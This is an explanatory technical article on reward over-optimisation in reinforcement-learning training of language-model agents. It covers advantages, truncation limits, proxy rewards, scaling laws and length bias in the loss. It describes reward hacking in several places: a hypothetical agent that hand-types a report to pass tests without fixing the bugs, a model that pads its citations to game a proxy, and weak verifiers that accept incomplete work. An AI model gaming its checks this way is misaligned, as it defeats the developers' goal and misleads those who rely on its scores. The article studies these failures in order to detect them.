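# Reward over-optimisation in long reinforcement-learning runs: response length, turn counts and context-limit truncation as warning signs

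## Training a language-model agent by reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a language model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and an update to the model's weights makes the choices behind the better attempts more likely. For example, suppose that over a week of training a coding agent this way, average reward rises from 0.41 to 0.46, the average attempt doubles in length from 15,000 to 30,000 tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes), and the share of attempts that hit a limit and stop unfinished rises from 3% to 18%. The agent may have learned to check its work and persist on hard tasks, and now need more room. Or the run may have reached over-optimisation, where further training raises the score without improving the real work, and the extra tokens are mostly padding. All three trends are consistent with both explanations, so telling them apart requires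 knowing how the training method assigns reward to individual tokens and what cuts an attempt short.

### One task, from prompt to score

An agent is a language model running in a loop. The model writes a message, usually with a command for a tool such as a Linux shell. Software called the harness runs the command and returns the output, and the model then writes its next message. The model being trained is the policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next token given everything before it. A turn is one model message and the environment's reply. A trajectory is a complete attempt, from the prompt to the last turn, which *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026) writes as τ = (a₁, o₁, …, a_T, o_T), where each a is an action by the model and each o is what the environment returned.

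Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) print selected files from one task in *SETA*, their collection of more than 4,500 terminal tasks for training. Like the tasks in Terminal-Bench, which *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) describes as the standard benchmark for terminal agents, it has four parts: a written instruction, a container (a disposable Linux machine), a set of tests and a reference solution. The instruction asks the agent to fix a Java program that should read ten logged events and write a report of how many fell in each month. The program has two bugs. Its date pattern does not match the timestamps in the log, so it crashes at once. The second bug is subtler and shows only after the first is fixed. Java counts months from zero, so January comes out as month 00.

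In a sensible trajectory, the agent might print the source file, compile and run the program, and get an exception. It then rewrites the date pattern and runs the program again. The report now exists but contains a line for "2011-00", so the agent adds one to the month, reruns the program, reads the report and declares the task done. At every turn, the model's input is the whole history: the prompt, its own messages and all the shell's replies. The context limit is the maximum number of tokens this history may contain.

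The verifier, a program that usually consists of a set of tests, then scores the finished trajectory. For the Java task, five of its checks are that the report has five lines, that no month is numbered 00, that April has three events, that the counts add up to ten, and that every line has the right format. An agent that fixed only the date pattern would pass three of the five (line count, total and format), even though every month in the report would be wrong.

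The score for that partial repair, which passes three of the five checks, depends on the reward design. A pass-or-fail reward gives it 0. Shen and colleagues use the fraction of tests passed, plus a bonus for passing all of them (0.2 in their text, 0.5 in their configuration table), so the repair would get 0.6. *T1* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a report on a terminal agent with 122 billion parameters, divides the number of passing checks by 20 for every task, so the repair would get 0.15.

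### One training step

Training alternates between two operations, as Wolfe, in *Agentic RL*, lays out: run the current policy on a batch of tasks to collect scored trajectories, then use them to update the weights. Between the scoring and the update comes the quantity that decides what the model learns. A raw reward of 0.6 means little until one knows what attempts at that task usually score. So the training code subtracts a baseline, and the result is the advantage: how much better a trajectory did than expected. In the basic formula the update follows the average of

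∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) · Aₜ

where π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability the policy gave to token aₜ in context sₜ, and Aₜ is the advantage. A positive advantage makes the token more likely in that context next time, a negative one less likely, and the size sets how hard the update pushes.

There are two common ways to get the baseline. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO, which uses a learned value function, a second network often called the critic, to predict the final score from the trajectory so far. When the only reward arrives at the end and the code applies no discounting, as in Yang and colleagues' setup, the advantage is Aₜ = R − V(sₜ), the final reward minus the critic's prediction at that point. Credit can therefore differ from one part of a trajectory to another. Suppose the critic predicts 0.3 at the start of the Java task and 0.7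 once the date pattern works. If the agent goes on to score 1, its opening tokens get +0.7 and its later ones +0.3. If it instead goes on to break the report and scores 0, the opening tokens get −0.3 and the later ones −0.7.

A critic requires a second large network, and the baseline it provides is only as good as its predictions. Yang and colleagues started one run with an untrained critic and found that at 30 of 58 logged steps its predictions added noise to the advantages instead of removing it. They trained the critic in advance for their main run. They needed a critic because they sample only one trajectory per task and so have no others from the same task to compare it with.

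GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, uses the siblings. The policy attempts the same task several times, and the group supplies the baseline:

A = (r − mean) / std

where r is one trajectory's reward, and the mean and standard deviation run over the group. Every token the model wrote in that trajectory gets the same A, useful steps and detours alike.

Of four example attempts at the Java task, one fixes both bugs, two fix only the date pattern, and one reaches the context limit before writing a report. That last attempt scores zero for now, and the report later discusses whether it should. The table shows the attempts' scores first by pass or fail, and then by the fraction of the five checks passed, with the 0.2 bonus.

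| Trajectory | Pass/fail reward | Advantage | Partial-credit reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both bugs fixed | 1 | +1.73 | 1.2 | +1.41 |
| Date pattern only | 0 | −0.58 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Date pattern only | 0 | −0.58 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Cut off, no report | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | −1.41 |

The pass/fail rewards have mean 0.25 and standard deviation 0.433; the partial-credit rewards have mean 0.6 and standard deviation 0.424. Under pass/fail, training discourages the half-repairs as strongly as the attempt that produced nothing. Under partial credit, it neither encourages nor discourages them, because their reward equals the mean. An advantage compares a trajectory only with the others in its group, so a positive advantage is not evidence that the work was good. If the other three attempts had all scored zero, a half-repair worth 0.6 would have had an advantage of +1.73, the same as a full solution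 under pass/fail.

The exact numbers also depend on how the standard deviation is calculated, as *OR Else* (2026) points out. Using n − 1 instead of n changes the pass/fail advantages to +1.5 and −0.5. Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to tasks on which the attempts scored nearly alike, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes. Tang, Tao and colleagues (2026) left out this division when they trained a 9-billion-parameter model to repair software in *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model*. Without it, the advantages here would be +0.75 and −0.25.

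If all four attempts score the same, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task in that step. This is common. In Tang and colleagues' plain GRPO run, with eight attempts per task and a pass/fail reward, every attempt failed in 51% of the groups and succeeded in 8%, so about 59% of the groups provided no signal. Shen and colleagues report that partial credit raised the share of tasks with usable variation from 49% to 86%, which explains much of its appeal.

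Both methods also restrain the size of each update. PPO does this by clipping the ratio of each token's new probability to its old one. With the common setting of 0.2, moving the ratio further no longer improves the objective once it passes 1.2 for a token with positive advantage, or drops below 0.8 for one with negative advantage. GRPO keeps this clipping. But clipping restrains each update only relative to the policy that collected the data, so hundreds of small updates can still change a policy greatly. A penalty on KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's output distribution has moved from a reference, usually the starting model, can restrain this cumulative change. *DeepSeekMath* calls such a penalty the standard guard against over-optimising a learned reward model. The three agent recipes above, from Yang, Shen and Tang and their colleagues, all set it to zero.

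### Two lengths and a turn count

The context includes the shell's replies as well as the model's own words, but the policy did not choose those replies, so training leaves them out. The code does this with a mask that marks each token 1 or 0, and only tokens marked 1 count towards the loss. *What Broke & Why* (2026) assigns 1 to the model's reasoning, tool calls and final answer, and 0 to tool results and retrieved passages. Without the mask, training would also push the model to predict the environment's output, and *Selective Rollout* (2026) reports large gradient spikes when unmasked output contains unexpected text.

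"Length" can mean either of two numbers. Trajectory length counts everything in the context and determines whether an attempt hits the context limit, while model-written length counts only the tokens the model writes, which are the ones training acts on. The two can change independently. For example, a command that prints a 20,000-token log takes the model perhaps ten tokens to write but adds 20,000 tokens to the context. Harness settings also affect trajectory length. Shen and colleagues' tool returns at most 1,000 characters of any output, the first 500 and the last 500, and saves the rest to a file. Without that rule, the same policy would produce longer trajectories and run out of context more often.

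The number of turns is a separate measure from the number of tokens. Shen and colleagues compare versions of one small model, Qwen3-8B, on a task of setting up the nginx web server. Before training, the model wrote 678 tokens over 13 turns and passed one of eight tests. After training, it wrote 15,709 tokens over 15 turns and passed all eight. The turn count hardly changed, but the tokens per turn rose from about 50 to more than 1,000. The extra length seems to have helped, though this is a single task. The untrained model with its built-in reasoning mode switched on wrote 7,402 tokens over 7 turns and still passed only one test.

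### What ends an attempt

A trajectory should end when the agent has finished, but it is truncated if it reaches a limit first. The four limits to watch are on context length, output tokens, turns, and time. Shen and colleagues' training configuration sets these at 28,672 tokens of context, 4,096 tokens per message, 30 turns, and 900 seconds for the agent's step. Their harness logs which limit ended each truncated trajectory.

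Logging which limit ended each trajectory is useful because the limits are reached for different reasons. Context may run out because tools return too much text. The output cap is usually reached during one long stretch of reasoning. Shen and colleagues trained with the model's reasoning mode off because it often exceeded the response limit in the first few turns and spoiled a substantial share of the trajectories. Long strings of small commands reach the turn cap. A timeout may come from a slow build or an overloaded server rather than from the policy.

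Yang and colleagues start 560 trajectories per step, keep the first 512 to finish and drop the rest, so that a few slow ones do not hold up the batch. They acknowledge that this creates a mild bias against the longest trajectories. A truncation rate computed only on the 512 would leave out the dropped trajectories, even though they were also cut off.

### Training budgets and evaluation budgets

Context and turn limits are often tighter in training than at evaluation. Tang and colleagues allow 64K tokens of context and 60 turns in training, against 128K and 150 turns in evaluation. The main reason is the amount of computation training requires. Their GRPO run needed 368 trajectories for every update (46 tasks, eight attempts each), whereas evaluation makes one attempt per task in each run and can leave the agent room to read, verify and submit. They also cite evidence that shorter horizons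 make training more stable. Wolfe describes a case from AgentGym-RL, a training framework for agents, in which performance rose early and then collapsed with a 10-turn budget from the start. Training was steady when the cap was raised from 8 to 12 to 15 turns, with 80 updates at each. Raising the cap lengthens trajectories whatever the reward is doing, so the curves from such a run need to be read alongside the schedule.

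The truncation rate in training is a poor predictor of the rate at evaluation. Training trajectories in Tang and colleagues' GRPO run averaged 52 turns under a cap of 60, so a large share must have ended at or near the cap. At evaluation, the same policy had 90 more turns. No training trajectory went past turn 60, so no reward directly shaped the agent's behaviour beyond that point.

Reported scores need the same care, because they can depend on the turn limit used in evaluation. Yang and colleagues trained with 84K tokens of context and evaluated with 96K and a one-hour time limit. They give the turn limit as 60 in their description of the evaluation harness but as 500 in their case study of failures. The trained agent averaged 94 turns in the evaluation that the case study covers, which is possible only under the larger limit. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve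 in LLM Agents?* (2026) compared trained agents with their base models at a range of turn limits and found that the trained agents' advantage shrinks, disappears or reverses as the limit tightens.

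## How a proxy reward comes apart from the goal

Suppose the five checks on the Java task's report were the only tests. An agent could pass them all without fixing either bug, by counting the ten events manually and typing the five-line report into the file itself. The developers wanted a working program, but because the verifier would check only the report, training would reinforce the fake report as strongly as a real fix.

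A score that stands in for the goal in this way is a proxy reward. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) calls a reward misspecified when it ranks outputs differently from how the developers would. Ranking matters because an advantage compares attempts with one another. If a verifier scores a bad attempt above a good one, it pushes the policy the wrong way, whereas adding 0.1 to every attempt's score would leave every GRPO advantage unchanged.

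Early in a run, the policy's average proxy reward and average true reward usually both rise. Over-optimisation is training past the point where true reward stops rising, even though proxy reward can still rise. True reward may then stay flat or fall. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses a stricter definition, which covers only the regime where more proxy reward lowers true reward. For agents the flat stretch matters too, because it uses computation and may produce a slower, wordier agent that solves no more tasks.

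Developers can rarely observe the true reward (G), but Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, built a setting where a program computes it exactly. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to explain why an access-control rule had allowed or blocked a request by citing the features of the request that determined the decision. One of their proxies rewarded "sufficiency", meaning that the cited features were enough to determine the decision, which a model can always achieve by citing every feature. After 150 steps, the proxy score was 0.940, but the true score on held-out cases had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. In one late explanation, the model cited eight features when only three determined the decision. In control runs trained on the exact reward, the true score rose to an average of 0.871.

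A badly chosen proxy can still improve performance on the goal for a while. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) describes a small model trained on grade-school mathematics with a reward for correct formatting alone. The model used the right format 97% of the time, and its accuracy rose about a third of the way from the base model's accuracy to that of a model trained on correct answers. The reward was misspecified from the start, but the final accuracy alone does not show whether accuracy had peaked earlier in the run.

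### Four problems that look similar

A trajectory is a case of reward hacking if it earns proxy reward without accomplishing the task. The hand-typed Java report is a hack even if it appears only once, in the first batch. Over-optimisation describes a stretch of training, so a policy that hacks a few tasks while legitimately solving more and more of the others is not yet over-optimised. Usage varies, and Wang and colleagues treat the two terms as near-synonyms, citing a formal definition under which hacking requires expected true performance to fall.

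Overfitting can happen even with a perfect grader, because the policy learns the training tasks instead of the skill. In *DAPO*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on mathematics problems with integer answers that a program can check reliably, and found that the final training reward often had little correlation with accuracy on validation problems. Testing the model on new tasks with the same verifier can reveal overfitting, while rescoring the same attempts with a better grader can reveal a faulty verifier. Both problems can occur in one run. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), a model learned to write programs for the Dafny proof checker. Its validation reward stayed below its training reward on average, which is consistent with overfitting, and there were also signs of over-optimisation later in training.

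When the optimiser is unstable, the proxy reward itself collapses. *TMAX* (Ivison, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a recipe for training terminal agents, reports that its training runs often collapsed after 300 steps. Reducing noise from the sandbox infrastructure could prevent this and allow smooth training to 1,000 steps, which suggests a fault in the training infrastructure rather than in the goal.

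Saturation means the reward has reached its ceiling and no longer distinguishes between attempts. When Arunkumar and colleagues rewarded only the correct word, "allow" or "block", the reward reached 1.000 almost immediately, and 137 of 150 steps gave no learning signal. The true score fell from 0.731 to 0.714, a change within the measurement error. A flat reward curve can therefore occur when a policy has simply stopped learning.

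### The 2022 experiment

Researchers first measured over-optimisation in chat models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people choose between pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the policy is then trained to maximise the reward model's score. To see when the policy stops improving, people would have to grade its answers throughout the run, which is expensive.

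In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a fixed "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and its scores were treated as the truth. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those labels. They then used PPO to train a policy, usually with 1.2 billion parameters, against one of the proxies, with the KL penalty set to zero. Because the gold model takes little compute to run, they could plot the true score throughout training.

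The gold score rose, peaked and then fell as the policy kept optimising the proxy. Larger proxies delayed the decline and raised the peak. More labels also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters started from a higher score and gained less than a smaller policy, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance from the initial policy, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was about the same.

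That distance is the horizontal axis of the curve they fitted. The KL divergence here averages, over the trained policy's answers, the logarithm of how much more probable each answer is under the trained policy than under the starting one. Gao and colleagues take its square root, d, and describe the true reward by

R(d) = d(a − b log d), where d = √KL

with R measured from the starting policy's score, in standard deviations of the gold score. The constant a governs the early gain and b how fast the proxy's errors eat into it. The slope of the curve is a − b − b log d, so the peak lies where log d = a/b − 1. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, that is log d = 1:

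| Distance d | KL = d² | True reward R |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.31 |
| 2.72 (peak) | 7.39 | 1.36 |
| 4 | 16 | 1.23 |
| 5 | 25 | 0.98 |
| 7.39 | 54.6 | 0 |

At d = 7.39 the true reward has fallen back to its starting value, but between d = 2 and d = 4 it stays within 10% of its peak while the KL quadruples. Gao and colleagues found that without a penalty, KL grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, so d grows roughly linearly with training. On this curve, a run could double in length around the peak with little visible change in a noisy held-out score, so a plateau would appear before the decline.

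A better proxy has a smaller b. The fit works with the same a for every proxy size and a b that falls as the proxy grows. In the example, lowering b from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from d = 2.72 to 4.48 and raises it from 1.36 to 1.79. The formula is an empirical fit and fails close to the starting point, where its slope would be infinite.

### Why true reward falls

Random error in the proxy does not explain the fall in true reward. Suppose the proxy equals the true reward X plus independent noise Z. Selecting for high proxy scores then also selects for high noise. If both are normally distributed, each extra point of proxy reward adds, on average, Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)) points of true reward. This fraction is one half when the noise varies as much as the true reward, and it stays positive however large the noise is.

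Gao and colleagues attribute the reversal mainly to policies producing answers outside the range the proxy was trained on, and they use length as an example. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy learns to score long answers highly, even past the length at which extra words stop helping. They had seen this problem in other experiments of the same type, where trained policies wrote very long answers even when a short one would have been better.

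The experiment does not account for errors in the gold model, which stands in for human judgement and may be wrong about what people want. It also does not cover deliberate manipulation of the grader, because the policies were too weak to do this.

### What KL can and cannot compare

Gao and colleagues also tested best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Its KL is log n − (n − 1)/n, so choosing among 60,000 answers gives only about 10 nats, the unit of KL under natural logarithms. Reinforcement learning uses far more KL to reach the same improvement or the same degree of over-optimisation. Gao and colleagues therefore warn against using KL to compare how much different algorithms have optimised. Some changes to a policy increase KL without affecting either reward, and a small, targeted change can alter behaviour greatly. When they plotted gold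 score against proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) reaches the same conclusion for a wider set of methods, including prompt revision: distance alone doesn't show which methods are more exposed to a proxy's errors. People running agents therefore can't assume that a KL threshold that worked under one training recipe will work under another.

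The experiment also casts doubt on the KL penalty as a guard against over-optimisation. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty acted like early stopping. It stopped the policy at a shorter KL distance from the initial policy, but the true reward at any given distance was the same as without the penalty. They caution that this result could depend heavily on their settings.

### How much reward a proxy can support

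The 2022 curve left open how far a policy should move when its proxy learned from a given amount of data. Aouad and colleagues derive an answer from a simplified model of the problem. Every possible response has a true reward, drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A prompt makes each response admissible with probability p. The policy starts from a base policy that has no information about rewards, and everything it learns comes from M pairwise comparisons, with the pairs chosen in advance, before anyone knows the rewards or the prompt. If the policy may move at most K nats of KL on average, its expected gain over the base policy is at most

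σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The first term in the brackets is a limit based on how far the policy moves. If the initial policy was chosen without information about the reward, a policy that stays within K nats of it can gain at most σ√(2K), however much reward information is available in training. The second term limits what can be gained from the comparison data. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are admissible for a given prompt, and the best of N normal draws is only about σ√(2 log N) above the average.

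For example, with 300,000 comparisons and p = 0.01, the two terms meet at K = 8.7 nats and the ceiling is 4.2σ. Ten times as many comparisons would raise the ceiling only to 4.7σ. Moving the policy further than 8.7 nats cannot raise the ceiling and gives the policy more opportunity to exploit the proxy's mistakes. Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend a KL budget that grows with log(pM). They also construct cases whose gains grow at the same rate as the ceiling. The result limits what is achievable, but does not by itself imply that true reward will fall beyond the limit.

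The experiments used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on M comparisons, with M between 600 and 300,000. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak true reward, compared with 99.0% for a curve in log M and 57.1% for a straight line in M. When the labels were noisy, the log M curve fitted this proxy slightly better than the √(log M) curve. For the two larger proxies with clean labels, the tests favoured the predicted √(log M) form. All these tests selected or reweighted responses sampled from a fixed model, without training a policy. A coding agent's verifier also doesn't learn from M comparisons, so the formula cannot be used to set a safe KL for a terminal run. The results do make it plausible that a fixed grader supports only limited improvement.

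### Tests are proxies too

When the reward comes from a set of tests, there is no learned reward model for the policy to exploit. For this reason, Yu and colleagues used a rule that gives a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and −1 for anything else. In a mathematics problem with an integer answer, that reward is close to the goal. Wang and colleagues object that unit tests and mathematics checkers still assess only a narrow result and not how the model reached it. In terminal tasks, a few assertions may not be enough to verify even the result.

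Ivison and colleagues measured how often this happens in their own data. A language model had generated 14,601 terminal tasks, each with its instruction, environment and tests. Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, then judged whether the tests enforced the instruction:

| Judge's label | Tasks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier too weak: an incomplete solution can pass | 11,160 | 76.4% |
| Answer or tests present in the starting environment | 1,592 | 10.9% |
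| No issue found | 1,125 | 7.7% |
| Instruction and verifier contradict each other | 441 | 3.0% |
| Other faults | 283 | 1.9% |

These are one model's judgements, and a label of "too weak" means that a shortcut exists, whether or not a policy found it. But the faults seem to have mattered, because the same recipe produced a better agent after the tasks were repaired. Other task collections have similar defects. Yang and colleagues had a model audit 15,000 synthetic tasks for hidden requirements, leaked tests, shortcuts and weak verifiers. The first semantic pass accepted 5,902, rejected 5,847 and classed the rest as borderline. Tests from real software projects also have gaps. Arunkumar and colleagues cite a finding by Rajan (2026) that 28.5% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of software repairs, accept an incorrect patch.

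Verifier errors in the policy's favour appear to be more dangerous than errors against it. In Arunkumar and colleagues' main set of runs, verifiers that scored too generously did more than twice as much damage as verifiers that scored too harshly, at the same rate of ranking errors. Their replications found a difference in the same direction but were too noisy to confirm its size. A weak test also scores too generously. How much harm it does depends on whether training reaches the behaviour the test overlooks, which is more likely in a long run.

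### Why developers watch length

Placing an agent run on the 2022 curve requires knowing its distance from the starting policy and its true reward. Many recent runs lack a continuous measure of either. Ivison, Yang, Shen and Tang and their colleagues all set the KL penalty to zero. Yu and colleagues dropped it because they saw no need to restrict a model that moves far from its starting point anyway as it learns long reasoning.

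Yang and colleagues omitted the KL penalty for a technical reason. Their model sends each token through a few of its many specialised sub-networks. During training, the policy reuses the sub-network choices recorded when it generated the text, while the frozen reference model makes its own. The two models therefore differ before any learning has happened, and a KL penalty would penalise the policy for that difference. A developer can log KL without penalising it, but only by running the starting model over the trajectories as well, and in a system like this one the measured KL would include the difference caused by the sub-network choices.

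True performance is even harder to track. Ivison and colleagues evaluated their agents every 100 steps in runs of 500. Yang and colleagues did so every ten steps, on 89 held-out tasks. Their scores ranged from 55.1% to 57.3% between steps 20 and 60, but repeated evaluations of a single checkpoint varied by about as much, so these scores could not show a small gain or loss. Training reward is available at every step, but it may not reflect true performance. It can also miss real improvement. In Yang and colleagues' run, reward levelled off after about 50 steps, but the held-out score later rose to 64.0%.

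Tokens and turns are already in the logs and are easy to count. Yu and colleagues typically read response length together with validation accuracy to judge whether an experiment is deteriorating. Yang and colleagues rewarded each passing test, so they tracked turn counts and sequence lengths throughout training in case a policy prolonged its attempts to collect more reward.

The curve relates true reward to distance from the starting policy, not to length. Length can affect that distance because the KL of a whole answer is the sum of the contributions from its tokens. If a policy wrote twice as much with the same average divergence per token, its KL would double and d would grow by a factor of 1.41, but the divergence per token may change. In Arunkumar and colleagues' sufficiency runs, the true score fell and citations multiplied while word counts stayed unremarkable, but on Shen and colleagues'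 nginx task, a much longer attempt was also much better. Neither Gao and colleagues nor Aouad and colleagues fitted a curve with tokens or turns on the horizontal axis, so we can't use their results to identify a length at which true reward should peak.

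## Why training makes trajectories longer

A reward that makes no mention of length can still change it. If longer attempts tend to earn higher advantages, each update makes long attempts more probable and the average length rises. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive an exact relation for any property of a model's output, which biologists know as the Price equation. For length it reads

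change in average length = Cov(ω, L)

where L is the length of an attempt and ω is its probability after the update divided by its probability before. Suppose half of a policy's attempts run to 10,000 tokens and half to 20,000, and an update makes each long attempt 2% more likely and each short one 2% less likely. The average moves from 15,000 to 15,100 tokens. That is easy to miss in one step, but a run takes hundreds of steps.

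Soubki and colleagues first checked the equation on an artificial policy with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions for each. They gave every action a "hitchhiker", a trait that the reward ignored but that was correlated with the quality the reward measured. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and rarer when it was negative, and the equation reproduced both curves. Length can be a hitchhiker, but the covariance can also turn positive because of the grader or because of a division in the loss function unrelated to the task.

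### Graders that score longer answers higher

Researchers first noticed the growth in length in chat models trained on human preferences, and many dismissed it as a side effect of PPO. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the improvement came from added length. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO in three settings: long answers to general questions (WebGPT), answers to technical questions (Stack) and multi-turn conversation (RLCD).

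| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the preferences | Human labels | Forum upvotes | Generated by a model |
| Average tokens before PPO | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain left at equal length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over the starting model, normal PPO | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over the starting model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

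*A Long Way to Go* measures how much of the reward gain remains at equal length by sorting answers into bands 20 tokens wide and comparing the reward before and after training within each band. On WebGPT almost none of the gain remained, so the policy had raised its reward almost entirely by writing longer answers. Stack kept more of its gain, perhaps because its answers were already close to the length limit when training began.

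For the last row of the table, Singhal and colleagues dropped the reward model and rewarded only closeness to a target length, with the formula 1 − |length/target − 1|. This reproduced nearly all of the improvement in win rate, but it doesn't show that the judges simply preferred longer answers. On WebGPT, the length-only policy averaged 118 tokens, about half as many as the normal PPO policy. Picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave 141 tokens and a win rate of only 48%. The length-only reward also worked less well without the KL penalty (53% on WebGPT). They suspect that the penalty kept the policy away from repetitive padding, so that it had to add description to reach the target length. The judges were also language models and may have had their own length bias.

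The reward models seem to be the main source of the problem. Within a batch, their scores correlated with length at between 0.55 and 0.72. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the WebGPT preference data by length, the correlation disappeared, but the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, which is close to guessing. The model had apparently learned little from that dataset except to score longer responses higher.

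Graders have improved since 2023, and the effect looks smaller in recent work on open-ended tasks, but it persists. In *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026) trained two models for 1,000 steps on 13,000 prompts for writing, instruction following and decision support. A learned reward model scored the quality of the responses. Qwen3-4B's responses grew from 3,792 to 4,207 tokens, and its average score on three benchmarks rose from 20.5 to 32.0. GLM-4.7-Flash's responses grew from 6,571 to 7,199 tokens, and its average rose from 43.0 to 60.3. Both averages rose even though scores on IFBench, a test of instruction following, fell from 29.2 to 26.9 for Qwen3-4B and from 53.0 to 40.1 for GLM-4.7-Flash.

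The growth of about 10% in response length does not seem to have been necessary for the gain. Weng and colleagues repeated the training with a small bonus for the shorter responses among those that already scored above average. Responses were then about 32% shorter than with the quality reward alone, and shorter than before training, while the two models achieved 102% and 98% of the earlier average gain.

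When a grader has this fault, reward rises with length across attempts, but much of the gain disappears among attempts of equal length. Unit tests don't score prose, so the effect should be weak for a terminal agent scored only by tests. It matters more when a judge model or a written rubric contributes to the reward.

### Dividing the loss by response length

The way the update is calculated can lengthen responses even when the grader is perfect. In its original form, GRPO averages the loss over the tokens of each response and then over the responses. A wrong answer with an advantage of −1 therefore contributes −0.001 per token if it is 1,000 tokens long and −0.0001 per token if it is 10,000 tokens long, so longer wrong answers are penalised less per token. Among correct answers, the same division reinforces each token of a shorter answer more strongly.

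*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) identified this bias. Its correction, Dr. GRPO, divides each response's summed loss by the same constant, such as the maximum number of tokens. It also drops the division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

The four attempts at the Java task, scored pass or fail, show how much the divisor matters. Suppose the successful attempt took 4,000 tokens and the three failures took 2,000, 4,000 and 20,000. The last two columns give the weight on each token, multiplied by 100,000 to make it easier to read.

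| Attempt | Tokens | Advantage | Divided by own length | Divided by 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 4,000 | +1.73 | +43 | +8.7 |
| Short failure | 2,000 | −0.58 | −29 | −2.9 |
| Medium failure | 4,000 | −0.58 | −14 | −2.9 |
| Long failure | 20,000 | −0.58 | −3 | −2.9 |

We assume for simplicity that each attempt's log-probability moves in proportion to its weight, and that these four attempts represent the policy. With the constant divisor, the covariance between weight and length is negative, so the average length falls. This is sensible because the failures were longer on average (8,667 tokens) than the success. Dividing each attempt by its own length makes the covariance positive, so the average length rises even though the attempts and their scores are the same.

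This happens because dividing by each trajectory's own length changes which average matters. With pass-or-fail rewards, this simplified policy gets longer when the harmonic mean length of its successes exceeds that of its failures. The harmonic mean is the reciprocal of the average reciprocal, so a few very long trajectories barely raise it. Here it is 4,000 tokens for the success and 3,750 for the failures, even though one failure, the one a developer would most like to discourage, ran to 20,000 tokens.

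Liu, Chen and colleagues compared the two losses on a 1.5-billion-parameter model learning competition mathematics. Responses grew as reward rose under both losses. They kept growing under GRPO after the reward gains had slowed, but levelled off under Dr. GRPO. Wrong answers on the test benchmarks were much shorter under Dr. GRPO, and accuracy held up. Dr. GRPO changes two things at once, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the length division. But since responses also grew under Dr. GRPO, some of the growth needs another explanation.

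Other measurements give limited support to the same conclusion. *R²PO* (2026) compares a GRPO model after 100 steps with its base model on 100 grade-school problems. Correct answers stayed at 212 tokens, while wrong ones grew from 281 to 295, but that increase is based only on the problems the models got wrong, which may be few. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) reports that a fine-tuning method produced longer outputs when it used both correct and incorrect answers than when it used correct answers alone. This is consistent with the argument in *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) that GRPO should lengthen responses if it learns only from failures and shorten them if it learns only from successes.

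Whether a current recipe still has the bias depends on its code. In March 2025, Liu, Chen and colleagues found that all five open-source PPO implementations they inspected, including the widely used TRL, OpenRLHF and verl, divided by response length, although the published PPO formula does not. DAPO, the recipe from Yu and colleagues, instead divides by the total number of tokens in the group, which gives every token the same weight. In November 2026, *What Broke & Why* still recommended Dr. GRPO when responses gradually lengthen but accuracy does not change.

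GSPO, a newer method that Weng and colleagues used for their runs, keeps the division by response length, but with GSPO it can make responses shorter. In *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained the same vision-language model with both methods under otherwise identical settings, and responses grew under GRPO but shrank under GSPO. They attribute this to clipping. GSPO clips whole responses instead of single tokens, and with the usual settings it discards more failures than successes. Successes then dominate the update, and among them the division favours short responses. In plain GRPO, they argue, the contributions of successes and failures roughly balance, so the bias matters less.

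Liu, Yin and colleagues cancelled GSPO's division by response length by multiplying each response's loss by its length. Responses grew faster, and accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics contest improved by up to 2.9% for a 7-billion-parameter model and 6.9% for a 30-billion-parameter one. Correcting the bias therefore lengthened responses in this experiment, although it shortened them in the other one. A developer who switches to an unbiased loss should expect length to follow the reward more closely, but not necessarily to fall.

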